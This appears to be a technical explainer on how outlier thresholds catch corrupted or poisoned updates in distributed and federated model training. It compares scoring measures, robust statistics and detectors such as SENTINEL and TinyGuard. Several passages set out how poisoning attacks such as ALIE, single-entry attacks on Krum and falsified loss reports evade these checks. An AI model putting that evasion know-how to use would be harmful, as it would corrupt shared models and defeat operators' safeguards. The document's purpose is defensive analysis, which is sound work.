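# Outlier thresholds for detecting corrupted updates in distributed machine learning

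## What is checked, and why there are no labelled attacks to learn from

Distributed training means training one machine-learning model on many machines. These may be thousands of processors in one data centre, computers at hospitals that don't share patient records, or the computers of volunteers who have never met. Each machine does part of the computation and sends in its result. Some results will be wrong because a chip has miscalculated or because whoever runs the machine wants to spoil the model. One common check assigns each result a number and flags results whose numbers are unusually far from the rest. The cut-off for flagging a result is called an outlier threshold.

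A worker is any machine or participant that computes part of the training, and an update is whatever it sends. An update is corrupted, whether deliberately or by accident, if it differs from what a correct computation would have produced on the data assigned to the worker, or on the worker's genuine data if it supplies its own.

### One training step

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters or weights, and training adjusts them so that the loss, a measure of the model's error on examples, goes down. In one step a worker runs a small batch of examples through the model (the forward pass), computes the loss, and then works backwards through the model (the backward pass) to obtain the gradient. The gradient has one entry per parameter, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose. The system averages the gradients of all workers and moves the parameters a little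 way in the opposite direction. In the simplest version, with n workers, gradients g₁ to gₙ, parameters θ and a step size η:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Every worker then continues from the new parameters.

Averaging is vulnerable to a single bad value. Suppose nine of ten workers send 1.0 for some parameter and the tenth sends −89. The average is −8, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction, eight times as far as it should. A worker that knows the sum S of the others' values can make the average of all n values equal any v by sending nv − S. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) notes that a single participant in a volunteer project can undo everyone's progress, even through an unintentional computing error.

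### Three ways to divide the work

In data-parallel training, every worker holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different batch. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many graphics processors (GPUs), explains that the workers usually average their gradients before each change to the parameters. This is the easiest case for an outlier check because all the updates start from the same weights and normally come from batches of the same dataset, so updates from honest workers should resemble each other. With a parameter server, one machine receives every gradient and can compare them. Most large systems instead use all-reduce, in which the workers exchange pieces of their gradients until each holds the average. In the variant that Gorbunov and colleagues build on, each worker averages only one slice of the gradient, so no worker sees another's whole update. A check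 there has to work slice by slice or use extra communication between workers.

In federated learning, each participant, usually called a client, still has a full copy of the model, but the data stays with the clients. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical round in which each client downloads the current model, trains it for several passes over its private data and uploads the changed parameters, which a server combines. The server can compare one client's update with another's, but it has no access to the data, so it cannot check whether an odd update came from odd data. Many systems also use secure aggregation, which *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) defines as cryptography that lets the server learn only the combined result and not the individual contributions. The server then cannot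 compare individual updates directly or compute a simple score for each client. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes partial solutions, such as computing similarities on encrypted updates or testing clients in groups, and notes that stronger privacy often leaves less information to filter on.

Pipeline-parallel training splits the model itself into stages held by different workers. In the playbook's example, the first GPU holds layers 1 to 4, the second holds layers 5 to 8, and so on. Each worker sends its activations, the intermediate values its layers produce, to the next stage. During the backward pass, each stage returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations it received. A checker between two stages can inspect both the activations and the gradients.

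*Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the robustness of such pipelines, points out that most people who start a decentralised run have the resources for only one pipeline, so each stage receives values from a single predecessor and has nothing to compare them with. Activations also vary more with the training data than gradients do. Running several copies of each stage makes comparison possible again, and *SENTINEL*, the detection system of Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), relies on such copies. Even with copies, checking activations has a problem that the other two forms lack. If stage 3 sends corrupted values, an honest worker at stage 4 will compute correctly on them and produce output that looks just as strange, so a check of that output alone will flag the honest worker.

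### How updates go wrong, and why nobody has labels

The innocent causes include software bugs and processors that return a wrong number without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Among hostile causes, Raj and colleagues separate data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, a client might swap the labels on its training examples and then train correctly on the result. In model poisoning, the client interferes directly with the training or the update. Free-riders want the finished model or the payment without doing the work, so they send something that takes little computation to produce. Dolatabadi and colleagues test manipulations including vectors of zeros, old values sent again, and noise shaped to look normal.

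Training a classifier to separate honest updates from corrupted ones would require many labelled examples, which are hard to get. Silent faults leave no record and attackers don't report what they changed, so the only sure way to label an update is to recompute it, which is the work a detector is meant to avoid. Corrupted updates are presumably also rare, so most of that computation would only confirm honest ones. Labels from one run probably wouldn't transfer well to another, because the size and shape of a normal update depend on the model, the data and the stage of training. Experimenters can get exact labels by corrupting updates themselves, but those labels cover only the kinds of corruption they thought of.

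This last limitation is serious for deliberate attacks. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2026), in *Bant*, describe how researchers first proposed sturdier ways of combining updates, and how others then designed attacks to get past them. One of these attacks, ALIE (2019), keeps its changes small enough to stay near the edge of the honest range. A classifier trained on the cruder attacks of earlier years would have had no example of it. Attackers can also change their methods during a run, which *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* lists among the things that make detection hard. Hardware faults are a milder case because they aren't designed to evade detection, and the main obstacle is that there are few examples to learn from.

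An outlier threshold can be set without labelled examples of corruption. It is based on normal updates, which are plentiful, and flags any update far outside their range as suspect. This assumes that most of the updates used to set the range are honest, and that corrupted updates fall outside it. The ALIE attack targets the second assumption by keeping corrupted updates close to honest ones.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

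An update may have billions of entries, but a threshold applies to one number, so the detector reduces each update to a score. The score is typically the distance between the update and a reference point, which can be the other workers' updates at the same step or a running average of past updates. The detector flags an update when its score passes the threshold.

Setting the threshold requires a summary of what scores normally look like. Five invented scores, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 41, have a mean of 12, which is larger than four of the five. Their median, the middle value, is 5. Their quartiles, the values a quarter and three quarters of the way through the ordered list, are 4 and 7, and the interquartile range (IQR) is the distance between them, 3. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the scores' distances from their own median. Those distances are 2, 1, 0, 2 and 36, so the MAD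 is 2. If the last score were 4,100 instead of 41, the mean would jump to about 824, but the median, the IQR and the MAD would not change. This stability matters because the scores used to set the threshold may already include corrupted ones.

A threshold could then be, for instance, the upper quartile plus 1.5 times the IQR. That comes to 11.5, and the score of 41 is well above it. Some textbooks and software compute quartiles differently, leaving out the median and taking the middle of each remaining half. The quartiles are then 3.5 and 24 and the IQR is 20.5, which raises the threshold to 54.75, so 41 passes as normal. The two conventions barely differ with thousands of scores, but with only a handful of workers the choice between them can change which workers are flagged.

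The exponential moving average (EMA) is for values that arrive over time. At each step it keeps a fraction β of the old average and adds the rest from the new value:

m(new) = β · m(old) + (1 − β) · x

If the five scores arrived in the order given, with β = 0.9 and a starting average of 3, the EMA would go 3, 3.1, 3.29, 3.66, 7.39. Older values fade gradually, so the EMA follows slow drift and smooths out noise. It is less robust than the median, since the single score of 41 roughly doubled it. A detector that uses an EMA as its reference point therefore has to keep suspicious values out of the average.

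How well a threshold works is a matter of counting two kinds of error. Imagine 1,000 updates, 20 of them corrupted, and a detector that produces these invented counts:

| | Corrupted | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 49 | 64 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The false alarm rate is the share of honest updates that the detector flags, here 49 of 980, or 5 percent. Recall is the share of corrupted updates that it flags, 15 of 20, or 75 percent. Precision is the share of flagged updates that are corrupted, 15 of 64, or about 23 percent. Even with a false alarm rate of only 5 percent, most flagged updates can be honest, because honest updates far outnumber corrupted ones. With 4 corrupted updates instead of 20, and the same recall and false alarm rate, precision would drop to about 6 percent. Raising the threshold generally reduces false alarms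 but also lowers recall somewhat.

In a live run, the operator knows only the right-hand column of this table, 64 flagged and 936 not, and can't tell how each row divides between corrupted and honest updates. The operator can estimate the false alarm rate from a period in which every worker is trustworthy, but can estimate recall only from corruption that someone has planted on purpose.

### Two alternatives to flagging

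Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of outlying updates, without identifying who sent them. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter's values, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest few before averaging. In the ten-worker example above, both give 1.0, where the plain average gave −8. Krum, from 2017, keeps the one update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) notes that a robust rule alone is not enough for provable protection, because some attacks are designed to bypass it. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) adds that such methods typically assume access to raw or lightly processed updates, and that some do worse when clients' data differ. Current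 methods such as Bant weight each update by how much it lowers the loss on a small trial dataset held by the server, and need only one reliably honest worker, where the older rules need a majority.

The other alternative is to do the work again. If someone repeats a worker's computation from the same weights and the same batch, the results should agree, and a disagreement means that one of the two is wrong, however ordinary both may look. But duplicating every worker halves what a fixed pool of machines can get done. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) give the same job to several providers, and a referee with little computing power finds the first operation on which they disagree. They estimate that this takes between two and ten times the original computation, compared with 10,000 times or more for a cryptographic proof of correct execution. Others repeat only a sample of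 the work. In the scheme of Gorbunov and colleagues, randomly drawn workers recompute another worker's gradient after each step, and the attacker cannot predict whose. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses tamper-resistant hardware to recheck only occasional steps, because that hardware is much slower than the GPU it checks.

Checking an update by repeating the computation can still require a threshold. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and two chips working correctly can give slightly different results. Arun and colleagues force the same order everywhere, which slowed a small Llama language model by around 60 percent. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) instead accepts any match within a tolerance. That tolerance only has to allow for rounding, whereas an outlier threshold must allow for all the honest variation between batches. In federated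 learning, the server cannot repeat the work because it does not have the data. Even if it did, a client that had swapped its own labels would pass, because it computed its update correctly from those labels.

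## Choosing what to measure on each update

A corrupted update that leaves the score unchanged will pass, however carefully someone has set the threshold. Take a short honest update, (4, −2, 2, −1), and a reference point, (4, −2, 1, −2), which could be the average of other workers' updates. A faulty or hostile worker might reverse the update to (−4, 2, −2, 1), triple it to (12, −6, 6, −3), or put the right values in the wrong places, as in (2, 4, −1, −2). Five common scores then come out as follows:

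| Update | Norm | Distance from reference | Cosine similarity | Flipped signs | Distributional distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 | 1.4 | 0.96 | 0 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Reversed | 5 | 9.9 | −0.96 | 4 of 4 | 1.0 |
| Tripled | 15 | 10.3 | 0.96 | 0 of 4 | 4.5 |
| Shuffled | 5 | 6.6 | 0.12 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |

### What each score registers

The norm of an update is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Squaring removes the minus signs, so an honest update with entries of magnitude 4, 2, 2 and 1 has the same norm as its reversed copy, √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5, although the reversed copy pushes the model in the opposite direction. The norm does reveal updates that are far too large or all zeros.

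*A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) describes two filters that use only norms. One discards the longest updates and the other shortens them. The reasoning is that a corrupted update no longer than an honest one can't do much damage. This is reasonable for one wild value but weaker for several reversed updates. If a quarter of the workers reverse updates that would otherwise have agreed with the rest, the average shrinks to half its proper length, although no update's norm has changed.

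Cosine similarity compares the direction of an update with that of the reference. It is their dot product divided by both their lengths, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). Dividing by the lengths removes all information about size, so an update with a similarity of 0.96 still has a similarity of 0.96 after being tripled. The share of flipped signs is a cruder measure. It is the fraction of entries whose sign differs from the reference, and an entry close to zero counts as much as a large one.

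A distributional distance compares the overall spread of two lists of values, regardless of which parameter each value belongs to. The version in the table, the 1-Wasserstein distance, sorts both lists and averages the gaps between values of the same rank. Shuffling the values has no effect on it, and reversing their signs has little effect when positive and negative values are about equally common.

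The plain distance from the reference rises in all three corrupted cases, but unlike the norm, it needs a good reference. Comparing every pair of updates also takes a lot of computation when there are many workers. *TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces each update to a short "fingerprint" made up of three kinds of norm; each layer's share of the total norm; the mean, variance and skewness of the entries; the share of entries near zero; and the share of the total size held by the few largest entries. The score is the distance between a worker's fingerprint and that round's median fingerprint, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of workers, not its square.

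Under these formulas, reversing the sign of an update changes only the mean and the skewness. The mean of a long gradient is usually tiny, while one of the norms sums the absolute values of perhaps millions of entries, and the formulas combine the features without first putting them on a common scale. Ordinary variation in the norms could therefore hide an exact reversal. Mahdavi and colleagues report that training withstood sign-flipping attacks, but their definition of the attack also lets the attacker rescale the update, which changes the norms.

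### Small changes in long updates

A distance combines the differences across all entries, so it can hide a small shift in the same direction in every entry. Suppose an update has a million entries, and each entry of an honest update differs from the reference by random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The distance is then about √1,000,000 = 1,000. If a worker adds 0.1 to every entry, the squared distance rises from about 1,000,000 to 1,010,000, and the distance rises to about 1,005, an increase of half a percent.

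If the noise in each entry were independent and constant in strength, honest distances would vary by less than 1 and the extra 5 would stand out. But the overall size of updates changes from batch to batch. If it varies by 2 percent, honest distances vary by about 20, which is enough to hide an extra 5. The shift still accumulates in the model without canceling. Over 100 steps it adds up to 10 per entry, about as much as one worker's random noise, much of which cancels.

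An attacker can also concentrate the damage in a single entry. *Cronus* (2019) describes an attack by El Mhamdi and colleagues on Krum, the rule that keeps the update closest to its neighbours. The attacker, who is assumed to know every honest update, copies the honest average in all entries but one and puts a large value in the other. In the million-entry example, the copied entries add nothing to the update's distance from the average, so the remaining entry can be off by 1,000, a thousand times the normal noise, before the update is further from the average than an honest one.

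Bulyan, by El Mhamdi and colleagues, checks whole updates first and then single entries. As *FedGraM* (2025) describes it, with n workers of whom f may be corrupted, Bulyan uses a rule such as Krum to select n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages only the n − 4f values closest to the median. With 20 workers and 3 possibly corrupted, it selects 14 updates and averages 8 values per parameter. A detector can apply the same idea by scoring each layer or block separately, so that noise in the other blocks doesn't hide a change in one, but each additional score adds another chance of a false alarm.

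### Peers at the same step, or an average of the past

How informative a distance is depends on the reference point. In data-parallel training, other workers' updates at the same step are a good reference because if gradients grow or shrink during training, they do so for all workers. These updates stop being useful when there are too few of them, when corrupted workers form a majority, or when honest workers hold very different data.

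The method of combining peers' updates into a reference value also matters. Suppose eight workers should all send about 0 for some value, but three of them send 100. The median is still 0, but the mean is 37.5, which is 37.5 away from the five honest workers and 62.5 away from the three corrupted ones. A tight threshold around the mean would flag all eight.

Comparing each update with a running average of past updates works even when a worker has no peers. The comparison becomes misleading when normal updates change faster than the average does, for example early in training or after a change in the data. It can also become less reliable gradually, because corrupted updates that pass the check enter the average and make later corrupted updates look more normal.

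A detector can also track each worker's updates over time. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) tests such a detector against an ALIE-type attack by colluding workers. No single update is an outlier, but over their recorded history the colluding workers move steadily away from the median until they pass the threshold. An honest client with unusual data could presumably drift away in the same way, so the method suits workers that share one dataset better than it suits federated learning.

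### SENTINEL's reference and its four distances

SENTINEL, published in March 2026 by Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis Research, combines comparisons to peers with comparisons to the past in pipeline-parallel training. Its standard experiment trains a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and 16 layers. Each layer is a stage, and eight workers run copies of each stage, for a total of 128 workers.

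All activations and gradients pass between stages through trusted machines called verifier nodes. The verifiers don't repeat the workers' computation, so they can run without a GPU. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that for a model with 4 billion parameters, a verifier costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker. They also assume that honest machines run the first layer and the last two, because someone who controls the inputs or the loss could corrupt training without sending anything unusual between stages.

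For each stage, the verifier keeps an EMA of the activations. The new value at step t is the mean over the d copies of the stage, which send h₁ to h_d:

m(t) = β · m(t−1) + (1 − β) · (h₁ + … + h_d) / d

A second average tracks the gradients. The decay rate β is 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients, so the averages reflect roughly the last ten and the last five steps, respectively. The verifier compares each new vector with m(t−1), the average from before the current step, so no update is compared with an average that already includes it. The average excludes flagged updates.

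The workers process different text at every step, so the average can't predict the exact activations. What survives in it is whatever activations have in common across texts. Honest updates are therefore always some distance away, and the verifier has to judge whether that distance is normal. It uses four measures:

- The mean absolute difference averages the gap between the update and the EMA over all entries. It responds to changes in size as well as direction.
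- The normalised Euclidean distance first rescales both vectors to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then averages the squared differences. If the rescaling uses all the entries together, the result equals 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two vectors. It then behaves much like cosine similarity, and tripling an update doesn't change it.
- The sign flip ratio is the share of entries whose signs differ.
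- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both sets of values onto random directions and compares the resulting distributions.

The verifier sets a separate threshold for each measure, based on the interquartile range of recent normal scores. If any of a worker's scores exceeds its threshold, the verifier flags that worker.

The verifier also has to detect changes in normal behaviour. If it flags more than half of the workers at a stage, it treats this as a shift in the data or the model, clears the flags and lets the average adapt. This rule is reasonable as long as most workers are honest, because corrupted workers alone could not then trigger it, but it would benefit a corrupted majority.

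### What the moving average adds

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested the moving average by setting β to 0, which removes the memory. The attackers sent old activations in place of new ones. Without memory, recall was 100 percent but precision was only 23.1 percent, and the model's final loss was 6.25. With the normal settings, precision and recall were both 100 percent and the loss was 3.83, about the same as in training without an attack. The decay rate mattered much less. Precision was 94.7 percent with β at 0.6 and 90 percent with β at 0.99, and recall was 100 percent in both cases.

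The percentages are consistent with a run that had 18 attackers. If so, the detector without memory would have caught all 18 but also flagged roughly 60 honest workers, compared with one or two at the alternative decay rates.

This is good evidence that SENTINEL needs its moving average, but it doesn't show that peers are a poor reference in general. The comparison used a mean, which corrupted workers can shift, rather than a median. The paper calls this mean the instantaneous average, but with β = 0 the formula gives the average from the previous step, when the workers were processing different text. The ablation also covers only one kind of attack, and the perfect score comes from that run. In the paper's main experiment, which had fewer attackers, precision against delayed activations was 88.9 percent.

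A moving average also depends on the detector's earlier decisions. Dolatabadi and colleagues noticed this when they added SENTINEL to SWARM, a system that sends each batch to whichever worker is free. In this setup, 32 coordinating machines act as verifiers, each with its own average. If one verifier misses an attacker, the attacker then receives batches from the others and can contaminate all their averages. The verifiers may then flag every honest worker at the attacker's stage. In a fixed arrangement, the damage is limited to one pipeline at worst.

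Comparing updates with a clean average can still fail to detect corruption. In the main experiment on the C4 text dataset, SENTINEL caught every worker that reversed its activations but none that reversed its gradients. This is probably because gradients from different texts point in many directions and largely cancel, leaving an average close to zero. Reversing a vector doesn't change its distance from zero, and about half its signs will disagree with a near-zero average whether or not it is reversed. Adding other distance measures from the same average wouldn't solve this.

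### Why four distances instead of one

In the second ablation, SENTINEL used one distance at a time against a mixture of attacks on activations and gradients. Three of the eight workers at each attacked stage were malicious. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only when both are high. Without any attack, the final loss was 3.82.

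| Distance used | Precision | Recall | F1 | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flip ratio | 42.9% | 83.3% | 56.6 | 8.88 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 40.0% | 94.4% | 56.2 | 6.33 |
| Normalised Euclidean | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0 | 10.27 |
| Mean absolute difference | 71.1% | 88.9% | 79.0 | 3.88 |
| All four | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8 | 3.83 |

Flagging a worker that exceeds any of the four distance thresholds should raise recall, because an attack that leaves three distances unchanged may still alter the fourth. On the same updates with the same thresholds, the four distances together catch everything that any one of them catches, but they also produce all of its false alarms. If each distance flags 1 percent of honest updates, the four together flag between 1 and 4 percent, depending on how often their false alarms coincide, and 3.9 percent if the false alarms are independent. Applying the four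 tests to both activations and gradients makes eight tests per step, which gives an honest worker about a 7.7 percent chance of being flagged at each step if the false alarms are independent.

The results in the table don't follow this pattern. Using four distances together gave lower recall than the sliced Wasserstein distance alone, but better precision than any single distance. Each row comes from a separate training run, and an early mistake in a run affects the detector's later inputs. A missed attacker damages the model and contaminates the reference, so honest workers start to look abnormal. The final losses fit this explanation, since training had clearly broken down in three of the four single-distance runs.

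The percentages also suggest that the runs had different numbers of attackers, with 36 in each single-distance run and 39 in the combined run. If those counts are right, using the sliced Wasserstein distance alone caught 34 of 36 attackers and flagged 51 honest workers, while combining all four distances caught 36 of 39 attackers and flagged 7 honest workers.

The combination did best, but the table doesn't show how much each distance contributed. The mean absolute difference alone kept the loss within 0.07 of normal, so the other three may have added fairly little protection against these attacks. The normalised Euclidean distance had a respectable F1 score but the worst loss. F1 counts every missed attacker equally, even though a few harmful ones can be enough to ruin a model.

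### Measurements from the workers themselves

In data-parallel training, each worker's loss and gradient can also serve as scores. In *Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose three measures of agreement between workers at each step: the standard deviation of their losses, the standard deviation of their gradient norms, and the average cosine similarity over all pairs of gradients. These measures are meant to expose large differences between workers that a smooth average loss can hide.

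These measures complement each other. Suppose eight workers send gradients of equal length, and every pair has a cosine similarity of c. If one worker reverses its gradient, the two standard deviations don't change. But 7 of the 28 pairs now have similarity −c, so the average similarity drops from c to c/2.

The average also doesn't require comparing every pair directly. If each of N workers divides its gradient by its norm to get a vector u, the average similarity is

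(‖u₁ + … + u_N‖² − N) / (N(N − 1))

and the sum can come from one additional all-reduce. That is still an extra exchange as large as the gradient itself, whereas losses and norms are single numbers.

All three measures describe the whole group, so an alarm doesn't identify the worker responsible. To find that worker, the operator needs each worker's loss, norm, and average similarity to the others. In the example, the reversed worker would have an average similarity of −c, and each of the others would have 5c/7.

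Li and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning a model of 1 billion parameters on eight processors. They gave all eight workers the same random seed, then changed one worker's seed, then gave every worker a different one. Losses and gradient norms spread further apart as more of the seeds differed. The measures therefore respond to differences between workers, but none of the workers was corrupted, and the paper reports no measurements of cosine similarity. Different seeds are also harmless in many training runs, so a threshold set with identical seeds could produce false alarms as soon as someone changes the configuration.

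Federated learning offers a similar signal over time, since clients can report their training loss with each update. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, the server computes how much each client's reported loss has changed since the previous round:

change = |new loss − old loss| / (old loss + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A very large change counts as a sign of poisoning. A very small one counts as a sign of free-riding, unless the loss is already so low that little improvement remains. The server needs no access to the updates, so the check can run alongside secure aggregation.

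In the test, five clients trained a model to classify handwritten digits for 20 rounds, and one falsified its reported loss. Final accuracy was 84 percent with the check and 41 percent with plain averaging. But plain averaging doesn't use the reported loss, so a false loss alone could not have lowered its accuracy. The attacker's update must have been harmful too, and the paper doesn't explain how.

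The experiment also makes detection easy, because the attacker falsifies the number the server monitors. A more careful attacker would send a harmful update and report a loss that falls a little each round, as an honest client's would. No threshold on reported losses can catch this attack. A hostile worker could also falsify the losses and norms that Li and colleagues collect, though these may still be useful for detecting hardware faults, where nobody is trying to make the numbers look normal. Against a hostile worker, the score must come from something the worker cannot choose independently of its update. SENTINEL's verifiers compute their distances from the vectors they pass on to the next stage, and the server in Bant measures the loss on its own trial data.

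## Choosing the outlier rule

After reducing each update to a score, a detector needs a rule for how far a score may lie from the others. Detectors for distributed training use five main kinds of rule. In the formulas below, x is one worker's score, and Q1 and Q3 are the lower and upper quartiles.

- Three sigma: flag x if it is more than 3 standard deviations from the mean.
- Tukey's fences: flag x if it is below Q1 − 1.5 · IQR or above Q3 + 1.5 · IQR.
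- Median and IQR: flag x if |x − median| ≥ k · IQR. SENTINEL uses this form, with k = 1.5 as the conventional value.
- Median and MAD: flag x if x > median + λ · MAD. TinyGuard uses this form, with λ between 2 and 3.
- Fixed removal: discard the q most extreme updates, or a fixed percentage of them, at every step.

The first four can flag nobody when all the scores are close together. Fixed removal always discards something.

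### False alarms when scores are normal

One way to compare the rules is by the share of honest scores each would flag if those scores followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Assuming for now that there are enough scores to estimate the distribution's centre and spread accurately, the three-sigma rule flags 0.27 percent of honest scores, about 1 in 370.

The quartiles of a normal distribution lie 0.674σ on either side of the mean, so the IQR is 1.349σ. Tukey's upper fence is 0.674σ + 1.5 × 1.349σ, or 2.70σ, above the mean, and the lower fence is equally far below it. The two fences flag 0.70 percent of honest scores. *When Tukey Meets Chauvenet* (Lin, Zhang and Tong, 2026) notes that a multiplier of 1.72 would put the fences at 3σ. It also describes Tukey's "outer fences", which use a multiplier of 3. Only about 2 normal scores in a million lie beyond these fences, which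 are 4.72σ from the mean.

SENTINEL's rule measures from the median instead of the quartiles. With k = 1.5, its limits are 1.5 × 1.349σ, or 2.02σ, from the median, and it flags 4.3 percent of honest scores, about six times as many as Tukey's fences. Dolatabadi and colleagues call their rule Tukey's fences and cite Tukey for the value 1.5. But in a symmetric distribution each quartile is half an IQR from the median, which puts Tukey's fences 2 IQRs from the median, so the median-centred rule needs k = 2 to match them.

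This matters less for SENTINEL itself, which adjusts k during training to keep the false alarm rate below a chosen level, such as 1 percent. With normally distributed scores, k would have to rise to about 1.9 for a 1 percent rate. A detector that copied the formula and SENTINEL's eight tests per step but fixed k at 1.5 would flag an honest worker in about 30 percent of steps, assuming false alarms in the tests were independent.

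TinyGuard's formula simplifies to a threshold of the median plus λ MADs in the original units. It subtracts the median from every score, divides by the MAD, and then sets the threshold at the median plus λ times the MAD of these rescaled scores. The rescaled scores always have a median of 0 and a MAD of 1, so the threshold for them is always λ.

The MAD of a normal distribution is 0.674σ, since half of all values lie within that distance of the centre. Statisticians often multiply the MAD by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) uses this factor. TinyGuard does not, so λ = 3 corresponds to 2.02σ, and a 3σ threshold would require λ = 4.45.

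These are the limits and false alarm rates that follow from the formulas for normal scores. They are calculations, not measurements from the detectors:

| Rule | Limit | Honest scores flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ± 3 standard deviations | 3.00σ | 0.27% |
| Tukey's fences | 2.70σ | 0.70% |
| Median ± 1.5 IQR | 2.02σ | 4.3% |
| Median ± 2 IQR | 2.70σ | 0.70% |
| Median ± 3 scaled MAD | 3.00σ | 0.27% |
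| Median + 2 unscaled MAD, upper side only | 1.35σ | 8.9% |
| Median + 2.5 unscaled MAD, upper side only | 1.69σ | 4.6% |
| Median + 3 unscaled MAD, upper side only | 2.02σ | 2.2% |

With 50 honest clients, normally distributed scores and λ = 2.5, TinyGuard would remove two or three clients per round even when nobody attacks. Mahdavi and colleagues write that it behaves just like plain averaging in that case, because honest clients cluster near the centre. But it would remove no clients only if the scores had unusually short tails.

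TinyGuard is also reportedly insensitive to its threshold, λ. In a test where a fifth of 50 clients reversed their updates, "detection precision" stayed at 0.80 for λ = 2.5, 5 and 10. Quadrupling the threshold would normally affect a working detector. The figure also equals the share of honest clients. A detector that flagged nobody would classify 80 percent of clients correctly, so the reported number may be the share of clients classified correctly rather than precision, and the threshold may have caught few attackers at any setting. The model's accuracy also barely changed, staying between 67.8 and 69.8 percent.

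The choice between one limit and two depends on the score. If the score is a norm, a lower limit is useful because it can catch a vector of zeros, which has a norm of 0. If the score is a distance from a reference, most attacks make it larger, and TinyGuard is designed to ignore unusually small distances. SENTINEL's formula flags both unusually small and unusually large distances. It could catch a worker that sends back something very close to the average instead of doing its work, but it would raise about twice as many false alarms as an upper limit alone when scores are symmetric.

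### How one bad value hides itself

The rates above are for a mean, quartiles and MAD computed from clean scores. A detector that computes them from the current step's scores will include any corrupted ones.

Suppose nine workers send updates. Eight are honest, with norms of 0.96, 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.05. The ninth is corrupted and has a norm of 3.0. The mean of all nine norms is 1.23 and the standard deviation is 0.67, so the three-sigma limit is 1.23 + 3 × 0.67, or about 3.2. The corrupted update passes, even though its norm is about three times any other.

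The other rules catch it easily. The quartiles are 0.99 and 1.03, so the IQR is 0.04 and Tukey's upper fence is 1.09. SENTINEL's form, with k = 1.5, gives a limit of 1.07. The median is 1.01 and the scaled MAD is 0.030 (0.02 before scaling), so a limit of three scaled MADs above the median is 1.10. None of these rules flags an honest worker here.

Rousseeuw and Hubert call this failure "masking": an outlier distorts the estimates so much that it no longer looks unusual. In the opposite failure, "swamping", distorted estimates make good values look like outliers. In their example, one of five length measurements was recorded as 63.1 instead of 6.31. The wrong value is only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, but more than 1,200 scaled MADs from the median.

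A larger error wouldn't help. In a sample of n values, the greatest possible distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, is (n − 1)/√n. To see why, let one value lie a distance d above the mean. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the other n − 1 deviations must add up to −d. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at −d/(n − 1) each, and is then d²/(n − 1). The sum of all n squared deviations is therefore at least

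d² + d²/(n − 1) = d² · n/(n − 1)

The sample variance s² is this sum divided by n − 1, so it is at least d² · n/(n − 1)². Rearranging gives d/s ≤ (n − 1)/√n.

The maximum z-score for five values is 1.79, which is why the mistaken length scored 1.79. The maximum is 2.67 for nine values, 2.85 for ten, and 3.02 for eleven. A three-sigma rule that takes its mean and standard deviation from the same values it tests can therefore never flag a worker when there are ten or fewer. Some software divides by n instead of n − 1 in the variance. The maximum is then √(n − 1), which is exactly 3 for ten workers, so a rule that requires more than 3 still can't flag any of them.

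With enough workers, a single attacker's score can be any number of standard deviations above the mean, but the limit for a group depends only on its share of the workers. Suppose a share p of the workers all have scores at least a above the mean. The rest must then average at least a · p/(1 − p) below it, and the variance (dividing by n) is at least a² · p/(1 − p). So the group's scores can't all be more than √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean. This limit is 3 for a group of 10 percent, 2 for 20 percent and 1.22 for 40 percent. A three-sigma rule can therefore never flag more than 10 percent of workers for high scores, however many there are.

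Leaving the worker under test out of the calculation is a partial remedy. The other eight norms in the example have a mean of 1.005 and a standard deviation of 0.029, which gives a limit of 1.09, and the corrupted worker exceeds it. But if the worker at 1.05 also sends 3.0, each corrupted worker raises the other's limit to about 3.37, so neither is flagged.

### Three sigma with ten clients

*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a rule of this kind for federated learning, in a method later renamed CustodianFL. The default experiment has ten clients, which makes it a useful test of the small-sample problem.

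The method has two stages. In the first, the server computes the cosine similarity of each client's model to the previous global model and to that client's own previous model. If any similarity is below a threshold, the server starts the second stage. It measures each client's distance from the previous global model, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these distances across all clients, including the suspected ones, and removes every client whose distance exceeds μ + λσ. To save computation, both stages normally use only the second-to-last layer of the model.

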